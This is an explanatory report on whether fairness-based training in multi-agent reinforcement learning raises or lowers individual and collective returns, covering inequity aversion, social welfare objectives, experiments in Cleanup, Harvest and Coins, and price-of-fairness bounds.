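# When equitable training improves or costs the performance of individual agents

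## What equitable training is and how its effect on an agent is measured

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and shifts towards the actions that have brought higher rewards. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at once in a shared environment, so each agent's rewards depend on what the others do. The usual practice is to train each agent on its own rewards or all of them on the sum, and neither method accounts for how the rewards are distributed among the agents.

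Equitable training is any method that rewards or forces a more even distribution of returns among agents. An agent's return is the total reward it collects from the environment in an episode (one complete run of the game), excluding any bonus or penalty that the designers added for fairness. Some researchers find that equitable training raises returns, and others find that it lowers them. But they often measure different things, so we need some definitions to see where they disagree.

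In this report, fairness means fairness among the agents themselves. *Survey on Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Gajane, Saxena and colleagues, 2022) separates "societal fairness", which aims to remove bias against demographic groups, from fairness in allocation problems such as sharing network capacity. Only fairness in allocation is relevant here.

### Markov games and returns

The standard model is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game. At each step, every agent chooses an action, and the environment's current state and the agents' actions together determine the probability of each possible next state. Each agent then receives its own reward. An agent's policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each available action in every state, or for every observation when agents see only part of their surroundings.

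Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, write the aim of agent i in the usual way, as choosing the policy that maximises

E[ Σₜ γᵗ rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) ].

Here sₜ is the state at step t, aₜ is the list of all agents' actions, rᵢ is agent i's reward, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. E is the average over chance events and the agents' random choices. Because aₜ includes the actions of other agents, whose behavior also changes as they learn, a policy that earns high rewards early in training may earn low rewards later.

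Researchers discount rewards during training but often report results as the sum of the raw rewards. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) defines an agent's return Rᵢ as the undiscounted sum of its rewards over the episode. Collective return is the sum or average of all the agents' returns.

### Two payoff tables

The smallest possible game has two agents and a single step, and a table describes it completely. In each cell below, the first number is the payoff to the agent choosing the row, and the second is the payoff to its partner. The first table is a prisoner's dilemma.

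| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The second is a stag hunt, in which two hunters can bring down a stag together but either can catch a hare alone.

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Hunt hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of policies from which no agent can raise its own expected return by changing its policy alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent earns more by defecting, whatever its partner does. It gets 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, even though each agent would earn three times as much if both cooperated.

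The stag hunt has two equilibria in which neither agent randomises. In one, both hunt stag, and an agent that switches to hare lowers its payoff from 4 to 3. In the other, both hunt hare, and an agent that switches to stag lowers its payoff from 3 to 0. Hunting stag has an expected payoff of 4 times the probability that the partner also hunts stag, while hunting hare always yields 3, so stag is the better choice only when that probability is above three quarters.

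Hughes and colleagues distinguish two motives for defecting. Greed is present when defecting against a cooperator yields more reward than cooperating with one. Fear is present when defecting against a defector yields more reward than cooperating with one. The prisoner's dilemma has both motives, while the stag hunt has only fear. The same terms apply to longer games, where "cooperate" and "defect" are whole policies instead of single moves. Such a game is a sequential social dilemma if universal cooperation yields more reward than either universal defection or cooperating among defectors, and at least one of the two motives is present.

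### Cleanup, Harvest and Coins

Three such games recur in the experimental literature. In Cleanup, agents earn a reward of 1 for every apple they pick in an orchard. A distant river fills with waste, which slows the growth of apples and, past a certain level, stops it. In Hughes and colleagues' five-agent version, each episode starts beyond that level, so nobody earns anything until somebody cleans the river. An agent at the river is not picking apples, so each agent has an incentive to wait in the orchard while others clean. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that it took at least three cleaners to make apples grow in *SocialJax*, a faster reimplementation of several of these games.

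Harvest has apples but no river, and an apple grows back only if others remain near it. In the 2018 version, the chance of regrowth per step is 5% with three or more apples within two squares, 2% with two, 0.5% with one, and zero with none. A patch that agents strip bare stays bare for the rest of the 1,000-step episode. Each agent does best in the short run by picking as fast as it can, but if all of them do so, the apples soon run out. In both games, agents can also fine each other with a beam, which lowers the user's reward by 1 and the target's by 50.

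*Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) uses Coins, a two-player game in which coins of two colours, one for each agent, appear on a five-by-five board. An agent earns 1 for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Picking up the other agent's coin benefits the agent that takes it but lowers the pair's combined return by 1.

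### Three ways to train for equity

Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, sort the existing methods into reward shaping, constraints and social welfare objectives.

Reward shaping here mostly means an inequality penalty. The best-known form comes from behavioural economics and is the basis of inequity-averse agents. With N agents, agent i trains on

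Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N−1) · Σⱼ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N−1) · Σⱼ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0),

where α is the weight on envy (earning less than others) and β the weight on guilt (earning more). Put the prisoner's dilemma through this formula and defecting against a cooperator is worth 5 − 5β. Once β reaches 0.4 that is no better than the 3 from cooperating, and mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. Mutual defection remains one as well, because a lone cooperator still gets nothing and now feels envy on top. The penalty has turned the game into something like a stag hunt.

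A fairness-weighted objective does not change the rewards, but it changes what the whole group maximises. In the main cases, this is the sum over agents of Rᵢ^(1−κ) / (1−κ), where Rᵢ is agent i's return and κ is the fairness exponent. At κ = 0, the sum is the total reward. At κ = 1, the formula is undefined and is replaced by its limiting form, the sum of the logarithms of the returns, which is known as proportional fairness. As κ approaches infinity, only the return of the worst-off agent counts.

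*Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes Using Reinforcement Learning* (Ju, Ghosh and Shroff, 2023) illustrates the differences with two jobs competing for one machine. Suppose the machine runs for 12 hours, job A earns 3 an hour and job B earns 1 an hour.

| Objective | Hours for A and B | Return of A | Return of B | Total | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward (κ = 0) | 12 and 0 | 36 | 0 | 36 | 0.50 |
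| Proportional fairness (κ = 1) | 6 and 6 | 18 | 6 | 24 | 0.25 |
| Worst-off (κ → ∞) | 3 and 9 | 9 | 9 | 18 | 0 |

The last column measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which sums the gaps |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over all ordered pairs of agents and divides by 2N times the total return. It is 0 when all agents earn the same return. When one agent earns everything, it is 1 − 1/N, which is 0.5 for two agents and approaches 1 in large groups.

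Proportional fairness, the least intuitive of the three objectives, holds when no move to another feasible outcome would make the agents' percentage changes add up to more than zero. For example, going from 18 and 6 to 36 and 0 raises job A's return by 100% and lowers job B's by 100%, so the changes sum to zero. In training, the method of Xu and colleagues gets this effect by dividing each agent's prospective gain by its current return raised to the power κ. At 18 and 6, with κ = 1, B's gains count three times as much as A's, which exactly offsets A's higher hourly rate.

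Logarithms are defined only for positive numbers, but returns in a game like Coins can be negative. A common fix is to add a constant to every return before taking the logarithm, but the constant can also change the result. In the machine example, adding 3 to both returns shifts the best schedule from 6 and 6 hours to 7 and 5, and a larger constant moves it closer to the schedule that maximizes total reward.

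The remaining approach is a constraint, under which the agents maximise total reward only among policies that keep inequality below some limit. In the example, capping the Gini coefficient at 0.25 gives the same six-and-six schedule as proportional fairness. Xu and colleagues consider constraints easy to interpret but hard to transfer between domains. They object to inequality penalties because many of them depend on past rewards, whereas a Markov game requires the reward to be a fixed function of the current state and actions.

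In the machine example, equity lowers the total from 36 to 24 and then to 18, which is the price of fairness in its simplest form. But a planner with full knowledge chose those schedules, while agents in Cleanup have to discover good policies themselves and may never find the ones that earn the most.

### Better than what, and for whom

"Fairness improves performance" can mean at least three things, depending on the baseline. The selfish baseline is the same agents, each trained only on its own rewards. The total-reward baseline is the same agents trained to maximise the sum of all rewards. The best attainable total is the highest collective return that any joint policy could achieve, whether or not training achieves it.

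Results from Guo and colleagues show how much the choice of baseline can change the conclusion. The table gives average returns in three of their games. In the "equal-reward target" column, training penalizes each agent whenever its reward differs from the average of the others' rewards. In the "half weight" column, each agent's training objective counts another agent's reward half as much as its own. This second scheme is closer to altruism than to equity because it ignores who is ahead, but it provides an intermediate case between the two trained baselines.

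| Game | Selfish baseline | Equal-reward target | Half weight on others | Total-reward baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 39 | 160 | 162 | 164 |
| Harvest (open map) | 67 | 68 | 283 | 420 |
| Cleanup | 0 | 51 | 1,780 | 970 |

In Coins, the equal-reward target does much better than selfish training and about as well as total-reward training. In Harvest, it does no better than selfish training and reaches about a sixth of the total-reward return. Half weight in Harvest gives four times the selfish return but a third less than total-reward training, so a paper could accurately report it as a large gain or a large loss, depending on the baseline. In Cleanup, it beats both. The equal-reward column may somewhat understate the method's performance, because Guo and colleagues tuned the penalty's strength for fully altruistic agents and then kept it fixed.

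The Cleanup row also shows that agents trained on total reward do not necessarily achieve the highest total. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026) found the same thing with a proper fairness objective in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*. Seven agents trained on proportional fairness ended up picking about 120 apples per episode in Cleanup, against about 40 for agents trained on total reward. The size of this gap depends a lot on how good the baseline's learning algorithm is. Four months later, Xu and colleagues compared fair and total-reward versions of two stronger algorithms and called the efficiency advantage in Cleanup minimal.

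No form of training can beat the best attainable total, so a claim that equity raises collective return is about what learning agents find in practice. A claim that equity lowers it may be about the attainable optimum, as in the machine example, and both claims can be true of the same game. In most of these games, nobody knows the optimum. Coins is an exception because coins appear at a known rate. In the version in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2019), the pair can collect about 50 in an episode if neither takes the other's coins. That figure can't be compared with the 164 in the table, which comes from a different implementation with its own settings.

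Equitable training may benefit the average agent, every agent, or the particular agent that received it. These outcomes can differ, as in the prisoner's dilemma. When both agents defect, each earns 1. If one switches to cooperating, the collective return rises from 2 to 5, but the cooperator's return falls to 0 while its partner's rises to 5. Both agents gain only if both cooperate. Economists call this a Pareto improvement, meaning that at least one agent's return rises and no agent's falls.

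Trained agents behave the same way. In the Coins experiments of Lerer and Peysakhovich, two selfish agents averaged 2 points each, and two agents trained on the sum of both rewards averaged 68 each. The score differences they report also give the mixed pairing: about −56 for the cooperative agent and 109 for its selfish partner. Replacing one selfish agent with a cooperative one thus lifts the combined return from 4 to 53, and costs the replaced agent 58 points. (Guo and colleagues' version of Coins is gentler. There an agent with a cooperative partner does best by cooperating too, which makes it closer to a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma.)

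Something similar probably happened in Xu and colleagues' Cleanup experiment. Under total reward, only two of the seven agents learned to harvest. If those two shared about 40 apples, at least one of them got 20 or more. Under proportional fairness, all seven did about equally well, so each got roughly 17 of the 120 apples. The most successful agent therefore most likely ended up with fewer apples, even though the group's harvest tripled.

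The choice of metric can also mislead. Where agents can fine each other, the number of apples collected does not match the group's total return, because each fine that hits subtracts 51 points from the total but no apples. The Gini coefficient does not show how much agents earn. It is 0 both for the two selfish Coins players with 2 points each and for the two cooperators with 68 each. Its formula also assumes that nobody's return is negative, so for the pair at −56 and 109 it is about 1.6, which is outside its normal range. Hughes and colleagues argue that no single number can track a group of agents with mixed motives. They report collective return, equality (1 minus the Gini coefficient) and how late in the episode rewards arrive, and for Cleanup they add the amount of waste the agents cleared.

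## The case that fair training raises everyone's return

The argument is that agents trained only on their own reward settle into behaviour that leaves all of them worse off than necessary. Adding a penalty for inequality to each agent's reward would make that behaviour less rewarding for the agent doing it, so the group would learn behaviour that is better for every member. The argument holds only if each agent's own return, excluding the penalty, is higher than it would be under selfish training.

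There is plenty of recent evidence for the first step. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) trained five selfish agents in Cleanup with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm. Together they earned about 248 points an episode, while the most productive groups in the same experiment earned more than 1,500. Language models have the same problem. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) put teams of five copies of one model into versions of Cleanup and Harvest with hidden rules. None of the eight models, which included GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, kept its Harvest orchard alive to the end of a trial. In Cleanup, nearly all the teams left the cleaning to fewer agents as the trials went on.

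The second step is harder to establish, and it starts from an idea in economics.

### Guilt and envy in the prisoner's dilemma

*A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999) proposes a single model to explain why people share in some laboratory games and behave selfishly in others. In the model, some people dislike unequal payoffs, and dislike them more when they are behind. The inequality penalty given earlier comes from this model, with weights α on envy and β on guilt. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 0 ≤ β < 1 and β ≤ α. A player with β = 0.5 who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. At β = 1, the player would throw a dollar away just to reduce the lead, which Fehr and Schmidt thought very implausible. They set no upper limit on α. A player with α = 4 who is behind would pay a dollar to reduce the richer opponent's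 payoff by $1.25.

In the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, an agent with these preferences faces the following utilities.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | −5α |
| Defect | 5 − 5β | 1 |

As before, mutual cooperation is stable if both agents have a guilt weight of at least 0.4. Each agent then earns 3, whereas selfish agents would each earn 1. Equal payoffs incur no penalty, so the whole improvement is in the agents' actual returns.

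But mutual defection also remains stable, however strong the guilt, because an agent that cooperates alone is the one that falls behind. So these preferences make mutual cooperation possible but don't guarantee it.

Both players also need to feel enough guilt. Fehr and Schmidt point out that if only one does, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, because the selfish player always defects and the other then does better by defecting too. Mutual cooperation can still happen if the selfish player moves first and the guilty one sees that move before choosing. The guilty player will copy the move, so the selfish player gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting.

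Cooperation is more fragile in larger groups. In Fehr and Schmidt's public goods game, each point a player contributes gives every member of the group *a* points, where *a* is less than 1, so the contributor loses 1 − *a*. A player with guilt weight β feels guilt that can offset at most β of that loss, so a player with *a* + β below 1 never contributes. If the number of such players, divided by the group size minus one, exceeds *a*/2, nobody contributes. With four players and *a* = 0.5, one such player is enough to stop everyone from contributing. Fehr and Schmidt estimated from how people split money in bargaining experiments that about 40% have a guilt weight above 0.5. At that rate, four strangers would all have a weight that high only 2.6% of the time. In the public goods experiments they reviewed, 73% of subjects contributed nothing in the last round.

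If players can pay to reduce each other's payoffs, however, one player may be enough to keep a whole group of selfish players contributing. That player needs enough envy to pay to punish free riders and enough guilt not to free ride. Fehr and Schmidt calculated that 61% of randomly drawn groups of four would meet these conditions, and in the experiment they were trying to explain, about 80% of subjects contributed everything they had. Their theory therefore requires nearly everyone to feel guilt when players can't punish each other, but only one player with enough envy and guilt when they can. Learning agents later showed the same pattern.

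### From a payoff table to a thousand steps

Fehr and Schmidt's formula compares payoffs that arrive together. In a long game one agent may eat an apple at step 40 and another at step 45, and a step-by-step comparison would count each of them as briefly rich and then briefly poor. Hughes and colleagues solved this by comparing running totals that fade with time. Agent j's smoothed reward at step t is

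eⱼᵗ = γλ eⱼᵗ⁻¹ + rⱼᵗ,

where γ is the discount factor and λ a setting that controls how fast old rewards fade. Agent i then trains on

uᵢᵗ = rᵢᵗ − α/(N−1) · Σⱼ max(eⱼᵗ − eᵢᵗ, 0) − β/(N−1) · Σⱼ max(eᵢᵗ − eⱼᵗ, 0).

(The formula here corrects a slip in the last term of the published version.) Every agent can observe every other agent's smoothed reward, which is a lot to assume outside a simulation.

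The smoothing also changes how much effect a given weight has. Hughes and colleagues got their best results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. A guilt weight (β) of 0.05 would make no difference in the prisoner's dilemma above, but in the long game the penalty recurs at every step while the agent is ahead. Suppose γλ is 0.95. An apple then contributes 1 to its eater's smoothed total when it is eaten, 0.95 one step later, 0.9025 the step after and so on, which sums to 20 over all steps. If no other agent has earned anything, the eater's guilt penalties add up to 0.05 × 20 = 1, the full value of the apple.

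The experiments used groups of five agents in Cleanup and Harvest. Each agent saw a 15-by-15 window around itself and learned independently with asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C), which trains a policy alongside an estimate of future reward. A3C collects experience from many copies of the game at once, and these experiments used 24. Agents in both games could fire the fining beam.

To confirm that these games were dilemmas, Hughes and colleagues trained some agents under restrictions that forced them to cooperate or defect. In Harvest, they stopped cooperators from picking apples in sparse areas. In Cleanup, they stopped defectors from cleaning and gave cooperators a small share of the group's reward as encouragement. They then plotted what one more agent would earn by cooperating and by defecting, for each possible number of cooperators among the rest. This plot, called a Schelling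 diagram, showed the temptation to defect in both games.

### Guilt in Cleanup, envy in Harvest

Selfish A3C agents did badly in both games. In a group of five guilty agents in Cleanup, two regularly cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group's return rose well above the selfish level. Envy had no such effect there. According to Hughes and colleagues, a guilty agent with more apples than the others can shrink the gap fastest by cleaning, since that grows apples for them to eat. An envious agent can fine a free rider, but the fine doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

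The result reversed in Harvest, where envy helped more than guilt. Five guilty agents did only slightly better than selfish ones. Envious agents did much better, and a single envious agent among five was enough, because it fined the others when they picked too fast. Harvest requires restraint, and a fine punishes overpicking when and where it happens. Guilt is a much noisier signal in this game because it depends on where the remaining apples are, which changes quickly.

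The beam's small penalty for its user probably helped. By Fehr and Schmidt's condition, a lone punisher in a group of five needs an envy weight of only about 0.09 if punishing takes a fiftieth as much from the punisher as from the target. This is a rough guide, because Harvest is not their public goods game, but a weight of 5 is far above that threshold.

### Fairness as an early warning

According to Hughes and colleagues, a preference about relative earnings helps agents that fail to learn from their own rewards because it makes credit assignment easier. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier action caused a later reward or loss. An agent that strips a patch of apples in Harvest may lose reward hundreds of steps later, along with everyone else, and a learning algorithm has great difficulty tracing that loss back to its cause. But taking too much puts the agent ahead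 of the others immediately, so a penalty on that gap punishes the harmful action well before the damage arrives.

They tested this by delaying the penalty. Delaying the guilt signal in Cleanup eliminated the gain in collective return, and delaying the envy signal in Harvest stopped the agents from policing each other effectively. Only the timing of the penalties changed, so this is good evidence that timing matters. It is weaker evidence that the signal has to be about fairness, because any extra reward that guides behaviour would probably be less useful if it arrived late.

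As a control, Mohamed and colleagues trained one set of Harvest agents with a bonus based only on each agent's own recent rewards. Seven selfish agents earned 211 points in total, and the poorest earned 28. With the bonus, the total was 302 and the poorest earned 31, the highest figure for the poorest agent under any method they tried in that game. A smoothed reward signal can therefore provide at least some of its benefit without comparing agents.

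### The argument in a Schelling diagram

Hughes and colleagues also give a theoretical argument, in an appendix that swaps the letters α and β. With the letters as in the main text, it goes as follows. In the short term a cooperator earns c and a defector earns d, with d greater than c. If x agents out of a large group of N cooperate, the average payoff is

d − (d − c)x/N.

A defector is ahead of this average by (d − c)x/N, so guilt reduces its payoff to

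d − β(d − c)x/N,

while a cooperator, who is never ahead, still gets c. As more agents cooperate, the defector's lead over the average grows and so does its guilt. Beyond some number of cooperators, the argument runs, cooperating pays even in the short term, and cooperation can sustain itself.

The appendix's only condition on the guilt weight β is that it be positive, which is not enough. The defector's payoff falls below c only when βx/N exceeds 1, and since x cannot exceed N, β must be greater than 1. In the prisoner's dilemma, a weight of 0.4 was enough because defecting also reduced the partner's payoff by 3 points, which made the gap between the two payoffs larger than the defector's gain. In the short-term diagram, the harm to others has not happened yet, so the gap and the gain are equal. Fehr and Schmidt ruled out weights as high as 1, and the experiments used 0.05.

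Smoothing can make the argument hold, though Hughes and colleagues do not make this calculation. An agent that earns r at every step has a smoothed total that approaches r/(1 − γλ), so the effective weight is β/(1 − γλ). With β = 0.05, this weight is greater than 1 whenever γλ is above 0.95. At an effective weight of 2, for example, cooperating is the better choice once more than half the group cooperates.

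Envy works from the opposite end. A cooperator trails the average by (d − c)(1 − x/N). Its envy lowers its own payoff by some multiple of that amount, α_C, and also leads it to fine others, which lowers the defectors' payoff by another multiple, α_D. If the fines fall mainly on defectors, α_D is the larger, and cooperating pays when

(α_D − α_C)(1 − x/N) > 1.

The left side is largest when nobody cooperates. If α_D exceeds α_C by 2, cooperating is the better choice until half the group cooperates. After that, envy is too weak to make the remaining defectors cooperate.

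This difference fits the results. Guilt needs several cooperators at the start, and Hughes and colleagues say that early learning in Cleanup produces them. Envy can work even when most agents start out defecting, as they do in Harvest. But the derivation assumes that fines hit defectors more than cooperators, and Hughes and colleagues give only plausible reasons for this: cooperative behaviour may happen to keep an agent out of the punisher's way, and punishers may avoid each other for fear of retaliation. They also developed the argument to explain results they already had.

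### Whether every agent gained

None of this shows that each agent's return rose, because Hughes and colleagues report measures for the whole group, not what each agent earned. A higher average together with a higher equality score would be reassuring, but the agent that did best under selfish training could still be worse off.

In Cleanup, a gain for everyone is plausible. If nobody cleans, nobody earns anything, so a cleaner that gets even a few apples is better off. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) interpret the Schelling diagrams of both games as showing that even an exploited cooperator earns more than it would if everyone defected.

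It is more doubtful that every agent gained in Harvest, because of the fines. Each hit lowers the group's total return by 51 points, and Hughes and colleagues concede that the agents lost "huge amounts of collective resource" through these fines. The number of apples picked rose far more than the return did. With one envious agent and four ordinary ones, the losses fall on whichever agents the beam hits, and some of those could have ended up with a lower return than in an all-selfish group.

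Jaques and colleagues noticed that the group in Harvest sometimes scores very highly because one agent never learns to pick apples, which leaves fewer agents harvesting the orchard. They discarded such runs and say that Hughes and colleagues had done the same. Excluding these runs is sensible for studying cooperation, but they show how easily collective return can rise while one agent gets nothing.

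Some small side experiments by Hughes and colleagues show more directly how the preferences affect an individual agent. Two agents were in separate rooms and could affect each other only by pressing a button. In one game, the button sent all of an agent's uneaten apples to the other room. Guilty agents pressed it significantly more often than selfish ones, although it could only lower their own return. In another, the button destroyed the other agent's remaining apples, and envious agents pressed it although they had nothing to gain. These games had no dilemma to solve, and the training only made one of the agents lose apples.

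Even in Cleanup, Hughes and colleagues found that guilty agents benefited only when most of the group shared the trait, as Fehr and Schmidt's model suggests. They call these agents "quite exploitable". Language models show a similar weakness without any fairness penalty. When *OpenSocialJax* put five different models into one game of Cleanup, Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning after two of the others had almost stopped. Its return was far lower than when it played with copies of itself, and the models that cleaned least gained the most.

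For fair training to raise everyone's return, the agents also have to be alike. Fehr and Schmidt predicted that cooperation would break down if the stakes were unequal enough. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) tests inequity aversion among agents whose apples differ in value. In *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025), inequity-averse agents failed to learn Cleanup when two of the four always started beside the orchard and the other two beside the waste.

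### A retest with each agent's return

Mohamed and colleagues report the missing figures. They rebuilt the inequity-averse agent, trained it with PPO and gave it a view of the whole map. They chose the settings using three trial runs and tested them on eight new ones. The table shows returns in Cleanup, with the group's total first and the lowest-earning agent's return in brackets. The last column shows results for their own variant, explained below.

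| Agents | Selfish | Inequity-averse, true rewards | Inequity-averse, estimated rewards and look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 373 (48) | 820 (216) | 664 (160) |
| 5 | 248 (5) | 964 (96) | 1,353 (252) |
| 7 | 313 (5) | 345 (11) | 1,006 (100) |

With three agents, the 2018 inequity-aversion method raised returns at every rank. From richest to poorest, selfish agents earned 172, 153 and 48, while inequity-averse agents earned 361, 243 and 216. Because the agents are interchangeable before training, none could have expected to earn more under selfish training. With seven agents, the gain almost vanished. The second-poorest agent's return fell from 31 to 23, though results varied so much between runs that this difference means little.

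In Harvest the method failed. Seven selfish agents earned 211 in total, while seven inequity-averse agents averaged −1,935, which was possible only because they fined each other. The 95% interval, plus or minus 4,576, is what one would get if one run out of eight produced nearly all of the loss and the other seven earned close to nothing. In that case, most runs avoided heavy fining but still ended below the selfish return. The 2018 Harvest result came from five agents, a different map and a different algorithm, so this failure does not refute it but suggests that it depends on its settings.

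Mohamed and colleagues suspect that the trouble in Cleanup comes from comparing past rewards. An agent that has just eaten appears better off than one that has been cleaning, even though apples are about to grow for the cleaner, so the comparison can signal unfairness where there is none. When they set the guilt weight high, their agents stopped eating and harvested nothing in any trial run, so the tuning settled on a weak penalty. They say they have not tested this explanation directly.

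In their variant, each agent learns to predict its own reward and uses this to estimate others' rewards from what it sees them do, so it no longer needs access to their actual rewards. It also estimates what it would go on to earn in another agent's position and adds that to the other's running total, so a cleaner with good prospects no longer counts as poor. With five agents, each collected about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning. The lowest earner received 252, slightly more than all five selfish agents combined. Agents at every earnings rank did better than their selfish counterparts, and this also held with three and seven agents.

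This is the best evidence that a dislike of inequality can raise everyone's return. However, when the agents could see only a 15-by-15 window, as in the original experiments, the look-ahead made them misjudge each other's prospects, and they earned nothing in Cleanup. Removing the look-ahead brought the total back to 111. Agents with access to true rewards and no look-ahead still earned 573 with the same restricted view.

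### Adding altruism to fairness

Hughes and colleagues had listed the reliance on past outcomes among the limitations of their own method. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, a paper in the format of a 2022 conference that appeared in July 2026, offers another remedy. Their agents judge each action by the returns that follow it, for themselves and for the others, and they combine those returns as

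u = (Σⱼ wⱼ Rⱼ^(1−κ))^(1/(1−κ)).

The weights wⱼ express altruism and the fairness exponent κ expresses the dislike of inequality. At κ = 0 the formula is a plain weighted sum, and higher values favour whoever has less. The main experiments used two agents, each of which gave its own return a weight of 0.3 and its partner's 0.7. The fairness exponent was 0.8 in Cleanup and 0.4 in Harvest. (Wei and colleagues write the exponent as ρ, which equals 1 − κ, and treat negative returns separately.)

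The paper compares these agents with selfish agents, agents trained on total reward, and inequity-averse agents like those from 2018. It makes Cleanup harder by having half of all cleaning attempts fail. It reports a total and an equality score for each method, and with only two agents, we can use these to calculate roughly what each one earned per episode.

| Training | Cleanup: richer and poorer agent | Harvest: richer and poorer agent |
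|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 100 and 20 | 247 and 243 |
| Total reward | 175 and 5 | 325 and 255 |
| Inequity aversion | 98 and 42 | 230 and 200 |
| Altruism and fairness | 191 and 119 | 374 and 346 |

In both games, the combined preference gives both agents higher returns than selfish training. It also gives both agents higher returns than total-reward training, which is a much stronger result. The Cleanup figures average ten runs of each method, but the Harvest figures come from one random seed, so they deserve less weight. Inequity aversion alone performs poorly. In Cleanup it roughly doubled the poorer agent's return and barely changed the richer one's, and in Harvest both agents earned less than selfish ones.

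The agents' behaviour in Cleanup accounts for much of the difference. Wei and colleagues counted an agent as a cleaner if it used the cleaning beam at least 50 times an episode. Under the combined preference, both agents were cleaners in nine runs out of ten. Under selfish and total-reward training, one agent cleaned and the other free rode in every run. With inequity-averse agents, both cleaned in two runs, only one cleaned in seven, and neither cleaned in one. When the cleaning beam worked normally, the combined preference led both agents to clean in only six runs out of ten, which suggests that agents share the work more readily when it is hard.

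Altruism may explain some of this, because an agent that values its partner's return more than twice as highly as its own is strongly altruistic. Wei and colleagues therefore varied altruism and fairness separately. In Cleanup, more altruism led to more cleaning, until the agents cared so little about themselves that both the work and the apples were divided very unequally. Raising κ from 0 to 1.2 did not significantly change the total amount of cleaning, but it divided the work and the apples more evenly. In Harvest with five agents, raising κ from 0 to 2 changed little, and even at 11 the return declined during training. With two agents, enough altruism removed that decline.

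Fairness may still have raised returns in Cleanup by changing how the agents divided the work. The pair trained on total reward spent almost as much time cleaning as the pair with the combined preference (28% in total against 30%), but one agent did all of it, and the pair earned 42% less. The two methods also differ in how much weight each agent gives its partner, so the comparison does not isolate fairness, but it is consistent with the idea that two agents sharing the cleaning keep the river clearer than one agent doing it all.

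## The case that fairness costs performance

Most of the gains in the previous section were over selfish training. The case that fairness reduces performance uses a much stronger baseline, the highest total performance the agents can attain. A short proof shows that fair training can never exceed that total.

Let Π be the set of all joint policies, and let J(π) be the collective return that the agents can expect from policy π. A fairness constraint limits the agents to a smaller set F, which contains only the policies that count as fair. The best policy in F also belongs to Π, so it cannot earn more than the best policy in Π:

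max J(π) over F ≤ max J(π) over Π.

The same reasoning applies to inequality penalties and fairness-weighted objectives. They may lead the agents to a different policy, but that policy is still in Π.

A fairness constraint lowers the highest attainable total reward only when every policy that reaches that total violates the constraint. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives the highest total and rewards both agents equally, so requiring equal rewards does not lower the total.

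The proof also compares two optima, and learning agents often reach neither, whether they train on their own rewards or on the total. Selfish training could end with a total of 2 and fair training with 6, or the reverse, and both results would be consistent with the proof. A fair objective could therefore beat total-reward training, as the next section discusses. The proof does not apply to a particular agent's return either. Job B in the earlier machine example, for instance, earned more under proportional fairness.

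### The price of fairness

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, worked out how large the loss can be. They defined the price of fairness as

(highest total − total under the fair solution) / highest total.

In the machine example, the price is one third for proportional fairness and one half for helping only the worst-off job.

Their best-known bounds rest on several assumptions. Nobody's utility is negative, and a central planner finds the exact fair solution. Every player would get the same maximum utility if the planner favoured that player alone. The set of attainable outcomes is also convex, which means that if two outcomes are attainable, so is any weighted average of them. With n players, the price is then at most

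- 1 − (2√n − 1)/n for proportional fairness, and
- 1 − 4n/(n + 1)² for max-min fairness, which raises the worst-off player as far as possible, then the next worst-off, and so on.

*Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025) shows that the first bound is slightly too high unless √n is a whole number, and gives the exact worst case. The max-min bound was already exact.

| Largest possible price | 2 agents | 5 agents |
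|---|---|---|
| Proportional fairness, 2011 bound | 8.6% | 30.6% |
| Proportional fairness, exact | 6.7% | 30.0% |
| Max-min fairness, exact | 11.1% | 44.4% |

Five jobs sharing one machine can produce the last figure. Suppose each job can yield at most 1. Three jobs reach that maximum in a third of the day, and the other two need the whole day. The highest total is 3, from running only the three quick jobs. Max-min fairness gives every job a third of its maximum, for a total of 1.67, which is 44% below the highest. The two slow jobs use two thirds of the day and yield only 0.67 between them. Proportional fairness gives each job a fifth of the day, for a total of 2.2, which is 27% below the highest.

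So the worst case is mild for two agents and gets worse as the group grows. With enough players, both bounds approach 100%.

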